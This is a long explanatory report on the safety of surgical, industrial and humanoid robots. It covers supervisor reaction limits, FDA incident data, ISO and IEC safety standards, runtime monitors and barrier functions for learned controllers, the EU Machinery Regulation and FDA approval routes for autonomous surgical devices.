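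A person watching the robot can't prevent harm if the instrument can reach the tissue before the person can respond and the robot can stop, or if the first visible sign of an error is the injury itself. In both cases, the robot has to stop itself. Bainbridge similarly concluded that industrial plants need a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds and without warning. She argued that engineers shouldn't build a plant if they can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

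A robot can also pause before each irreversible step and wait for approval. Before a cut, the surgeon could then check the clips for as long as necessary, and reaction time would no longer matter. But waiting slows the work. In *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control*, a robot that had to close valves took 105 seconds on average when fully automated and 174 when it waited for a person to set points along its route, though the fully automated robot failed to reach its goal more often. Bainbridge notes that people who have to log readings can write down the numbers without noticing what they are, and a surgeon could likewise start pressing an approval button out of habit.

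### What incident reports can show

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed reports on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013 in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of reports about medical devices. According to a later review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, they found 10,624 reports from an estimated 1.75 million procedures, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions.

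The most common specific problem, in 14.7% of reports, was burnt or broken pieces of an instrument falling into the patient. Electrical arcing accounted for 10.5%, unintended activation of an instrument for 8.6%, and system or software errors for 5%. In 7.3% of cases, surgeons switched to a non-robotic technique, which requires them to have kept up their skill in it.

Hardware failures are also the most common problem in later analyses. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) examined 521 reports on hip-replacement robots from 2017 to 2021. Of the 546 events described, 55.7% were hardware failures during the operation.

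The reports can't prove that a robot caused an injury. *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* says each one describes an incident in which a device *may* have caused or contributed to a death or injury, or a malfunction that could do so if it happened again. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must submit reports, while doctors and patients can choose to. A death during a robotic operation could therefore be among the 144 even if the patient would have died in ordinary surgery.

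These reports can't give a reliable injury rate either. The medicolegal review gives an average of 83.4 reported injuries or deaths per 100,000 procedures from 2007 onwards. If hospitals reported only half of such events, the true rate would be twice as high. Publicity could also increase the number of reports without any change in safety, and the number of procedures is an estimate. The Swedish factory study could estimate a rate more reliably because it followed a known group of 270 robots for two and a half years. It recorded 15 accidents, or one for every 45 years of robot operation, though it may also have missed some.

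Reported event rates were 2.2 times as high in fields such as heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology, where surgeons use robots more. Less practice with the robot might explain the difference, but so might sicker patients and riskier operations.

Failures of supervision are especially hard to find in this database. If a surgeon misreads the anatomy and cuts the main bile duct while the robot works perfectly, nobody may think to report it as a device problem. Since most surgical robots are teleoperated, the database can also contain few cases of a surgeon supervising a robot that worked by itself.

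### Do the remedies work?

Helping a person take over can save several seconds, at least in cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020), drivers took over in 4.4 seconds on average with an interface that supported them through touch, compared with about 8 seconds with the baseline. A surgical instrument moving at 10 millimetres per second would travel 44 millimetres in 4.4 seconds. Similar help might let a surgeon deal with bleeding sooner, but the surgeon would still take over too late to prevent a wrong cut.

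The robot can also ask for help before it fails. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that a supervisor who decides when to intervene has to watch constantly and predict what the robot will do next. In the study, a da Vinci research robot instead estimated its own uncertainty while handling soft tissue and requested help when necessary. This should reduce the burden of watching, but a robot that estimates low uncertainty when it is about to fail won't request help, and a supervisor who is used to being called may not be watching.

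People seem to trust a robot only slightly less after it asks for help than after it succeeds. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), people supervised a robot while doing a separate tracking task. Their average trust rating was 7.4 after the robot succeeded, 7.0 after it asked for help and 6.6 after it failed. These ratings don't show whether people's trust matched the robot's actual reliability. Interrupting the robot without being asked also disrupted people's tracking. They scored below 75% whenever they did so, compared with averages of 82% to 89% depending on the speed of the task.

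Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too large to correct. For example, a robot might squeeze tissue harder as its grip slips, so the surgeon sees nothing wrong until the tissue tears. Showing the gripping force, or sounding an alarm when it rises unusually, would give the surgeon some warning.

To counter the loss of skills, she recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or practice in a simulator. A simulator must closely reproduce the real system to teach fast, accurate reactions, and it cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. She therefore also advised teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems.

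It is unclear how much practice would be enough. The Polish doctors did an average of 34 colonoscopies each without the software in the three months after it arrived. If the software caused their detection rate to fall, that much unassisted work was not enough to prevent it. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene. If so, a hospital with a very reliable robot would have to keep paying for its surgeons to practise operations the robot normally does.

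## Which safety rules apply to robot arms and hands near people?

Where a supervisor can't react in time, the robot has to stop itself, so its designers must decide when it should stop and what it should do with whatever it is holding. For factory robots, many of those decisions follow ISO 10218, an international standard revised in 2025. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers. Part 2 is for the companies that install robots, and it covers the gripper, the parts and the surrounding safeguards as well as the arm. The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers commonly use it to show they have met their legal duties.

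### Stopping, keeping a distance and limiting force

The oldest protection is a fence with a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it. ISO 10218 also lets people share the robot's space in four ways. The robot can stop when a person comes near and stay still until they leave. It can keep moving as long as it could still stop before reaching them. It can touch them if its force and speed are too low to injure them. A worker can also lead the arm by hand, using a control that stops the arm when they let go.

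The detailed limits for robots sharing space with people used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. ManufacturingTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reports that the new edition absorbed it. The older document's future is less clear. A contributor to the revision writes in Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* that it will become a separate standard "in due course", and ISO (2025) still lists it as a complement to Part 2 of ISO 10218. ISO's page is weak evidence because it also lists "refined definitions of anti-bribery functions" as part of the robot standard, an apparent error.

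The new edition applies these limits to collaborative applications, meaning the whole job rather than just the arm. This makes sense because an arm that is harmless with a padded gripper is dangerous with a knife. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the revision also divides robots into two classes with different requirements for safety functions, and adds a test of the maximum force robots in the lower class can exert.

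### How far away is far enough?

A robot that keeps its distance has to start braking early enough to be still by the time a person reaches it:

distance = person's travel + robot's travel while reacting + robot's stopping distance + allowances

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a halt.

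- The person keeps walking for the full 0.4 seconds and covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it starts to brake.
- While braking, its average speed is half its starting speed, so it covers 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 metres.
- The allowances add 0.15 metres, for errors in the measured positions and for an outstretched hand that the sensor picks up late.

The total is 1.04 metres, and the person's walking accounts for most of it. A slower robot can work closer to people because it travels less and stops sooner, which gives the person less time to walk. The table assumes the same reaction time, allowances and braking rate at each speed.

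| Robot's speed | Braking time | Person's travel | Robot's travel | Allowances | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.15 m | 0.46 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.15 m | 1.04 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.6 s | 1.12 m | 0.80 m | 0.15 m | 2.07 m |

A robot can therefore slow down in steps as someone approaches, instead of stopping every time a person walks past. Slower sensing increases the distance it must keep from people. In the 1-metre-per-second case, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres, so a camera system that takes half a second to recognise a person would need more than 2 metres.

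The calculation also depends on the person behaving as expected. Someone who runs at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds the robot needs, which is more than the separation distance. If people are likely to run, the designer has to assume a higher speed or put up a fence.

### When contact is allowed

If the robot may touch people, its speed limit depends on how hard it would hit them. A simple model treats the body part as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision:

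½ × effective mass × speed² = force² ÷ (2 × stiffness)

highest speed = force limit ÷ √(effective mass × stiffness)

The effective mass combines the moving mass of the robot with the mass of the body part, and is smaller than either. Suppose the force limit is 150 newtons, and an arm with a moving mass of 5 kilograms hits a hand with a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. The effective mass is then about 0.54 kilograms, and the robot may move at up to 0.75 metres per second.

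If the person's hand is resting on a table, it can't move out of the way. The effective mass is then the robot's full 5 kilograms, and the highest allowed speed falls to about 0.24 metres per second. So designers have to find places where the arm could trap someone, and either remove them or slow the robot there.

The force also has to act over a large enough area. A push of 150 newtons through a flat pad of 10 square centimetres causes a pressure of 0.15 newtons per square millimetre. The same push through a tip of one square millimetre causes a pressure a thousand times higher.

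### Why surgery needs different limits

Surgical instruments are sharp or narrow, and they have to touch the patient. A surgical robot could not be used if it had to stop whenever a person came within 1.04 metres. Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes all medical uses from its scope.

Some of the factory reasoning still applies outside the patient's body. An assistant at the operating table stands within reach of the robot's arms, and an arm could hit the assistant by accident, so limiting the arms' force and speed makes sense there for the same reason as in a factory.

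Inside the body, designers have to limit contact rather than prevent it. They can limit the workspace, for example by making the instrument pivot at the port or by adding a virtual fixture around the bone to be cut. They can also limit the force, but no single limit suits a whole operation. A pull that safely lifts the gallbladder might tear the cystic duct, and a scalpel can cut an artery with hardly any force. The limit has to vary with the instrument, the tissue and the step, so either the robot has to identify all three or the surgeon has to specify them.

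The main international standard for surgical robots is IEC 80601-2-77, from 2019. In an article cited by Nagy and Haidegger, Chinzei calls it the first international standard for such robots. It adds to the IEC's general standard for electrical medical equipment. That standard is based on single-fault safety, which means the equipment must not create an unacceptable risk when any one part or protection fails.

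If a joint has only one position sensor and that sensor sticks, the controller receives a reading that shows too little movement and drives the arm further, possibly into the patient. With two sensors, the controller can compare the readings and stop the arm when they disagree. If the instrument is moving at 100 millimetres per second and the robot detects the fault and stops within 20 milliseconds, faster than any supervisor could respond, the tip travels at most 2 millimetres.

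A second sensor helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. Suppose each gives a false reading once in 10,000 hours. If the faults are independent, both sensors fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If 1% of faults affect both sensors, perhaps because fluid has leaked into the joint, a double failure happens about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often. With only two sensors, it's also impossible to tell which reading is right when they disagree. A third allows a majority vote, so the robot can keep working when stopping would be harmful.

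Single-fault safety is less useful against the mistakes of a learned controller. A network may mistake the main bile duct for the cystic duct even when every part of the robot is working perfectly. A second copy of the network wouldn't help, because it would make the same mistake. A different network trained on different recordings might catch some errors, but both could easily misidentify the same unusual anatomy.

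### Is a stopped robot safe?

Detecting a fault is only useful if the robot has a safe state to enter. For a factory arm, that usually means braking and then cutting power to the motors. In other situations, the simplest stop can cause harm.

| Situation | Simplest stop | Possible harm | Safer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm has pinned someone against a wall | Lock the brakes | The person stays trapped | Let people push the arm away by hand |
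| Jaws are closed on a bleeding vessel | Release the jaws | Bleeding restarts | Keep the grip, switch off any cutting current and alert the surgeon |
| Gripper is pulling on the gallbladder | Hold still | Tissue tears as the patient breathes | Ease the tension slowly |
| Humanoid is standing beside a worker | Cut the power | The robot falls on the worker | Stay balanced, or kneel before cutting the power |
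| Home robot is holding a pan over a lit stove | Hold still | Burns or a fire | Put the pan down and turn off the stove |

Safer responses to a fault require more of the robot to be working than simple ones do. Even keeping a grip on a blood vessel requires power, or jaws that stay shut without it. Easing the tension requires a working force sensor, which might be the part that has failed. Designers may have to choose a safe state for each step of a task and check that the robot could still reach it after any single fault.

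The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), its new law on machinery, leaves room for choices about how a machine stops. An emergency stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements. A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if it wouldn't reduce the risk. The Regulation also distinguishes a normal stop, after which the machine cuts the energy to its motors, from an operational stop, such as when a humanoid stands and waits, in which the power stays on and the machine must monitor that it remains still.

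Power failure is harder to make safe in a humanoid. Under the Regulation, a loss of power must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the machine must not drop anything it holds. If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall toppled over with its feet in place, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, faster than if the head had dropped straight down from that height. The manufacturer could keep people out of the area where the robot could fall, or add a reserve battery that lasts long enough for it to kneel, though the battery wouldn't help if a knee motor was faulty. The Regulation allows for objectives that current technology can't meet, but the design must then come as close to them as possible.

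### Robots that balance, and robots outside factories

ISO is writing a separate standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. Development began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company that takes part in the work. The draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will become ISO 25785-1. In June 2026 it was at the committee stage, when national members comment on a first full draft. A public enquiry and a final vote normally follow. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

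Engineers still have no agreed way to measure some of the things such a standard must limit. According to The Robot Report's summary, an IEEE study group on humanoids called for measures of stability, test methods and rules on how a robot should behave when it falls. Without them, two manufacturers could both call their robots stable and mean different things.

Committee members have also limited the draft to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, leaving household and surgical robots to other standards. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. This exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, because a humanoid can lose its balance whoever is steering it. The draft would presumably still cover a robot that walks by itself but sometimes needs an operator's help.

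The relevant standard for robots in homes, shops and hospital corridors is ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. Its planned replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers both personal and commercial uses and treats physical contact with people as part of a robot's normal work. The final draft entered formal approval in July 2025, according to a standards distributor's listing, but was still awaiting approval in June 2026.

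| Standard | Robots covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installations | Published in 2025 |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Surgical robots | Published in 2019 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance | Committee draft, June 2026 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots outside industry and medicine | 2014 edition, with a final draft of its replacement in June 2026 |

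These standards classify robots by where they work, which suited machines built for one place. But a humanoid could load parts in a factory, stack shelves in a shop and hold instruments in an operating room without changes to its body. Its manufacturer would need to consult at least three standards, none of which fully covers a balancing robot that works among the public.

### Putting limits on a learned controller

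Engineers can't check every movement that a neural network might produce, because the number of possible camera images is practically unlimited. They can put a simpler program between the network and the motors and check that instead. A monitor of this kind, part of what engineers call a simplex architecture, works roughly as follows:

1. The network proposes the next short movement.
2. The monitor calculates where that movement would leave the arm and how fast it would be going.
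3. It checks the result against fixed limits, such as the edge of the workspace, and checks that a simple backup controller could still bring the arm to a safe state from there.
4. If the movement passes, the arm carries it out. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

The monitor can be small enough for engineers to test thoroughly or even to prove correct. They don't need to understand the network, since all its commands to the motors must pass through the monitor. But the guarantee covers only what the monitor can measure and what someone has written into its rules. Like the boundary on a joint-replacement robot, the monitor gives no protection if the surgical plan is wrong. It also depends on a backup controller that can bring the robot to a safe state, and such a state may not exist while a vessel is bleeding.

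#### Control barrier functions

A monitor that waits until the last moment and then takes over can make the robot jerk. A control barrier function restricts the robot more smoothly. The engineer chooses a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary, such as the distance between the instrument's tip and a protected zone around the bile duct. The controller then has to satisfy one condition:

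rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. If α is 2 per second, the tip may approach at up to 20 millimetres per second from 10 millimetres away, but only 2 millimetres per second from 1 millimetre away. The tip can keep getting closer to the boundary without crossing it. At each step, the software looks for the command closest to the network's that satisfies the condition, so it leaves the network's command unchanged when the tip is far away or moving in a safe direction. This method slows the instrument before it reaches the boundary, whereas a spring-like virtual fixture pushes back only after the instrument has crossed it.

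The mathematical guarantee holds if the distance is correct and the motors respond as the model predicts. If the software's distance reading is always 0.3 seconds old, a tip that starts at rest 10 millimetres away and moves as fast as the condition permits will end up about 1.2 millimetres past the boundary. A smaller α would prevent this but slow the approach. If the software has lost track of the duct, the instrument can enter the zone while still satisfying the condition.

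Many harms are also hard to express as an *h*. Distance to a surface is easy to write down, but clipping the wrong tube can't be defined as a distance, and the robot would have to recognise the tube correctly before it could calculate anything.

#### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can also compare the camera image with the training recordings and stop the robot or call for human help when they differ too much. This could catch some problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as severe scarring around the gallbladder that looks unlike anything in the recordings.

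The engineers have to choose how large a difference should trigger an alarm. Suppose the software checks 10 images per second during a 10-minute procedure, or 6,000 in all. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary images, the robot will stop about six times without good reason. Reducing that to one false alarm in ten procedures requires an error rate of 1 in 60,000. Raising the threshold achieves this but also makes the software miss more unfamiliar images. Requiring several flagged images in a row would also cut false alarms, but it would delay the response.

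Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would miss errors in familiar ones, such as mistaking an ordinary-looking main bile duct for the cystic duct. After an alarm, a person or a backup controller still has to deal with the problem. Nagy and Haidegger consider the hand-over in an emergency one of the most serious concerns about surgical autonomy. They expect robots at level 3 and above on their scale to recognise an unexpected event and either deal with it or request a hand-over, so the robot's own reaction time becomes critical.

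The three methods can work together. A barrier function can keep the instrument away from a known structure, a monitor can enforce the order of the steps, and a detector can trigger a request for help when the scene looks unusual. But all three will miss a wrong decision that stays within the permitted space, follows the permitted order and looks ordinary.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, manufacturers will soon be able to use some of these methods to meet a legal duty. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers factory robots and many other machines, but not machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances covered by EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, so the maker of a home robot would first have to establish whether its product counts as such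 an appliance. Surgical robots fall mainly under medical-device law.

The European Union has added specific requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with different levels of autonomy:

- The control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- The machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software, and someone must keep the data for a year.
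- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves.
- Where relevant, the machine must communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why.

A monitor or barrier function can keep a robot within its movement space. Keeping the robot within its defined task is much harder if it runs a vision-language-action model, which accepts instructions in ordinary words. A manufacturer could define the task as loading one type of bearing, but "tidy the kitchen" has no obvious limits. A narrower definition makes compliance easier but reduces what the customer gains from a general-purpose robot.

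Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. A robot that retrains itself overnight on the day's recordings would therefore need safeguards that retraining can't alter. The designer must also avoid monitoring tasks that require people to concentrate for long periods. If authorities enforced that strictly, a manufacturer could hardly rely on a person to watch a robot all day for rare errors.

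It is unclear which machines count as self-evolving, because the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition (Intertek, 2025). Intertek, a testing company, argues in a summary of its analysis that a network with fixed parameters may still qualify if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. That reading would include nearly every learned controller. A narrower reading would cover only machines that keep learning after sale. Intertek sells compliance services, so it has a commercial interest in the broad reading, but its argument is a reasonable warning to manufacturers who assume that freezing the network exempts them.

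The definition matters because some of these systems need an independent assessment. According to a European Parliament summary, a third party must assess six categories of product, including safety components that use self-evolving machine learning and machines with such software built in. The requirement applies to learned software only if it performs a safety function. A network that recognises an approaching person and stops the arm would trigger it, but a network that chooses how to grip a part would not if a conventional scanner stops the arm. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep their safety functions simple and separate from the learned controller.

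#### Supervising from a distance

For autonomous mobile machines, the Regulation also allows a remote supervisor to use the supervisory function only to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices must be working. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations, and it must not operate if the supervisory function is inactive. It must also perform its safety functions by itself, even while carrying out the supervisor's orders, and either work in an enclosed zone or detect people and obstacles nearby.

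A remote worker who takes control and finishes folding a shirt does more than this function permits. The Regulation would seem to treat that person as a driver, a term that includes someone who guides a machine by remote control. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if a regular confirmation signal fails to arrive. A company that offers both kinds of help would need to build its robot to meet both sets of rules and make clear which set applies at each moment.

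#### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, the European Union amended the Machinery Regulation as part of a wider package on AI. The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will now apply to machinery through the Regulation instead of directly. The European Commission has to add these requirements to the Regulation through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that this should spare manufacturers two separate assessments of the same machine, though how well it works will depend on what the Commission writes.

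The starting date has not moved, despite requests from industry. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone the cybersecurity provisions because the relevant standards were not expected until late 2026. According to ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, several associations had also proposed delaying independent assessment of AI systems until at least two years after official guidance was ready. ETUC opposed both delays. According to IBF Solutions' summary, it argued that companies that had so far ignored the cybersecurity requirements would not use the extra time to meet them. The industry's complaint about timing is still fair for AI, because from January 2027 until the Commission's additions apply, manufacturers will have to satisfy the Regulation's existing rules on self-evolving behaviour without a settled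 definition of the term.

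## How do regulators decide what a surgical robot may do on its own?

The FDA has to authorise a surgical robot for particular uses before a manufacturer can sell it in the United States. The agency looks at how risky the device is and whether something similar is already on the market. It has no separate approval for autonomy, but giving the software more to do can change both assessments. European and Chinese regulators also classify robots by risk, but put them in different classes.

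### Three routes to the American market

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Heather Agler, a deputy director of the FDA office that reviews surgical devices, describes the main regulatory routes for classes II and III in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (2026).

| Route | Devices | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
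| 510(k) | Usually class II, with a similar device already on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the older one |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on the market | General rules, plus special ones for this type of device, are enough to control the risk |
| Premarket approval | Class III | The device is safe and effective in its own right |

A 510(k) compares a new device with an older one, called the predicate. To be substantially equivalent, the new device must have the same intended use. Its technology can differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

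A 510(k) can still require evidence from patients. SS Innovations (2026) applied by this route to sell its SSi Mantra robot in the United States for gallbladder removal. The FDA asked for more information, and in October 2026 the company replied with results from an expanded human study. The study also covered human factors, meaning whether people can use the device safely. The company expects the FDA to finish its review in early 2027.

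The evidence usually covers a short period. In an older safety notice, the FDA said it had generally checked whether complications within 30 days were comparable to those of other surgical techniques. Thirty days is long enough to detect many injuries from a wrong cut, but not to see whether a cancer returns. For cancer operations, the FDA expected evidence on outcomes such as local recurrence.

De Novo is harder for the first manufacturer than for its successors. Memic applied by this route in 2019 for its Hominis surgical robot. Once the FDA accepts such a device, competitors can cite it as the predicate for their own and use the less demanding 510(k). They must also meet the special rules the FDA wrote for the first device. Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System* lists some of the rules for a small robot called MIRA. The manufacturer must test whether people can use it safely in every intended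 setting. The label must summarise the clinical results, including adverse events, and state that nobody has evaluated the robot for treating or preventing cancer.

### Predicate creep

The predicate in a 510(k) may itself have reached the market by comparison with something older. Over several generations, small differences can add up to a device that has little in common with the first one, which critics call predicate creep. For a surgical robot, it might happen like this:

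1. Robot A holds the camera wherever the surgeon puts it.
2. Robot B moves the camera to keep a chosen instrument in the middle of the picture.
3. Robot C also chooses which instrument to follow.
4. Robot D also holds tissue with a second arm and adjusts the pull.

Under the FDA's 510(k) process, each manufacturer compares its robot only with the one before it, so nobody compares the latest robot with the first. Moon Surgical's Maestro, which the FDA cleared through this process, already recognises instruments in the image and moves the camera by itself, as Agler describes.

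Safety can drift in the same way. Suppose reviewers accept a robot if its complication rate is at most 0.5 percentage points above its predicate's. The rate could then rise from 2% to 4% over four generations without any robot failing its comparison. Comparing each new robot with the first one as well would prevent this.

The FDA can stop a chain of equivalence claims when a new function raises a new kind of safety question. Robot D should not be cleared as an equivalent of C, because pulling on tissue can tear it, which moving a camera can't. The steps from A to B and from B to C are harder to object to, because each looks minor alone. There is a good argument for allowing small steps, since requiring a full trial for every change would delay improvements such as a faster emergency stop.

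In September 2023, the FDA issued draft guidance on choosing predicates and on when a 510(k) needs clinical data. According to Citeline's *FDA Issues Three Draft Guidance Documents*, the agency considers such changes necessary as devices become more complex. Better predicates should help, though a reviewer would still have to examine the whole chain of predicates to see how much the devices had changed.

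### When autonomy changes the class

Agler writes that adding autonomy can move a device out of class II, so that it needs premarket approval. The risks she lists include the machine carrying out an error before anyone can interrupt it, software failing to adapt to unusual anatomy, and the people watching deferring to the software or losing track of the patient's condition. She says bench tests, animal and clinical studies, and human factors testing may reduce such risks.

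So far, however, working alone has not been enough to put a surgical robot in the highest risk class. TSolution One, which mills bone without anyone holding the tool, came to market through a 510(k), and AquaBeam came through De Novo. Both do one narrow job, following a plan that the surgeon has approved. A robot that decides which tube is the cystic duct would be harder to keep in class II, because no predicate device makes that decision and a mistake can be fatal.

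A device can also move down a class as experience accumulates. The first insulin pump that adjusted its own background dose needed premarket approval in 2016. Three years later, the FDA put a similar controller in class II through De Novo.

The closest precedent for an autonomous surgical robot may be what the FDA calls physiologic closed-loop devices, such as insulin pumps and machines that manage breathing or anaesthesia. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, these devices have a sensor that measures something in the patient, an algorithm, and an actuator that delivers or removes energy or a substance such as a drug. A robot that uses its camera to guide clipping has the same three parts. But a robot can't undo a cut, whereas a breathing machine that gives slightly too much oxygen can give less a moment later.

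Software that only gives advice sometimes falls outside the FDA's control. To do so, it must meet all four conditions that Agler lists, one of which is that it doesn't process medical images. The FDA would therefore regulate software that analyzes the endoscope's picture, even if it only suggests clipping the duct.

### Devices and the practice of medicine

In the United States, the FDA regulates devices and the states license doctors. Federal law bars the FDA from interfering with a practitioner's decision to use a legally marketed device on their own patient. In a safety notice, the FDA warned that surgeons were using robots for mastectomies although nobody had established that this was safe and effective. It could also restrict what manufacturers claimed, but it could not stop surgeons from using the robots this way.

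This arrangement assumes that a licensed person makes the medical decisions. Yang and colleagues pointed out in their 2017 editorial that a robot at level 5, and possibly level 4, would be practising medicine as well as being a device. Suppose a robot finds heavy scarring around the gallbladder and has to choose between continuing and asking for open surgery. The FDA can test how well the software recognises scarring, but a doctor normally judges whether continuing is right for the patient, and no state licenses software to make that judgement.

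Keeping a surgeon formally in charge avoids the legal problem, but it protects the patient only if the surgeon has the time and information to overrule the robot. Otherwise, the software makes decisions under the surgeon's licence. Regulators could instead authorise the software to make specific decisions, requiring evidence for each. This would expand the FDA's role, but it seems more honest than treating a surgeon's press of an approval button as medical judgement.

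### The draft guidance of September 2026

The FDA discussed surgical robots publicly as early as 2015, in *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices*, a paper it wrote for a workshop. Its first formal guidance on them appears to be a draft from September 2026, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). FDA guidance is not binding, but manufacturers usually follow it because it describes what reviewers will look for.

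*FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) lists the main areas that the 50-page draft covers. The right-hand column of the table adds an example of what could go wrong in each area.

| Area in the draft | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| System stability and latency | The instrument oscillates or follows the surgeon's hand too late |
| Instrument motion and position control | The tip stops a few millimetres from where the surgeon put it |
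| Visualization | A poor picture makes the main bile duct look like the cystic duct |
| Software | A wrong calculation moves an arm |
| Wireless technology and cybersecurity | Interference blocks commands, or an intruder changes them |
| Sterilization | A reused instrument carries an infection |
| Clinical data | The robot passes its bench tests but injures patients |
| Labeling and training | A surgeon uses the robot in a way that nobody tested |

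These areas suit a robot that copies a surgeon's movements. A manufacturer can measure latency and position error directly, but neither measurement shows whether software would choose the right tube.

According to Medmarc, the draft covers teleoperated, software-controlled systems under a qualified practitioner's direct control or supervision. It excludes autonomous robots and remote teleoperation, though the FDA says some of its recommendations may be relevant to them. It also excludes robotic catheters, so even if the stroke robots that ARPA-H is funding were teleoperated, the draft would not cover most of them.

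The guidance's scope is unclear for robots that work alone while a surgeon watches. TSolution One may be covered because it operates under a practitioner's supervision, but it isn't teleoperated while it mills. A da Vinci robot with one automatic function, such as keeping tissue taut, would raise the same question. The FDA could resolve this by applying the guidance to each function instead of the whole machine.

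RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements, align it with the agency's other guidance, and address questions about animal testing and simulation. The request for consistency is reasonable, since a manufacturer shouldn't have to test the same software twice under two sets of instructions. The case for lighter cybersecurity requirements is stronger for a console wired to a robot in the same room than for one connected to a wider network, but a system that starts out wired within one room may later be connected to a wider network.

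Simulation could reduce the number of animals that manufacturers need for testing. But it is a poor substitute for physical tests of learned control, because a real robot can perform much worse than its simulated version, as Shahid and colleagues found. A simulator is probably more reliable for training surgeons or checking that an alarm works.

### The December workshop

For the robots it left out of the draft, the FDA scheduled a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invites manufacturers, healthcare providers, patients and the public to describe their experience with such devices. According to Medmarc, the topics include:

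- what terms to use;
- the main technical considerations;
- the probable benefits and risks of autonomy and remote operation;
- future policy, including for devices still in development.

Agreeing on terms would be useful because researchers and manufacturers can use "autonomous" for anything from one step to a whole operation. If a rule depends on whether a robot is autonomous, the FDA has to say which functions count as autonomous.

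Autonomy and remote operation also need different evidence, although the workshop covers them together. A remote surgeon still makes the decisions, so the new risks come mainly from delay and lost connections. With an autonomous robot, the new risk is that the software makes the wrong decision. A robot that takes over when the connection fails would need evidence on both kinds of risk.

Remote surgery also involves agencies that don't regulate medicine. The Society of Robotic Surgery's *Medical Device Regulation* (2026), a draft agenda for a meeting with regulators, lists the Federal Communications Commission and another telecommunications agency alongside the FDA. It distinguishes full remote surgery from remote proctoring, in which a distant expert advises the operating surgeon. The FDA had approved no device for long-distance surgery by October 2025, according to Healthcare Brew (2025).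 The FDA allowed the 2026 operation in Florida only as research.

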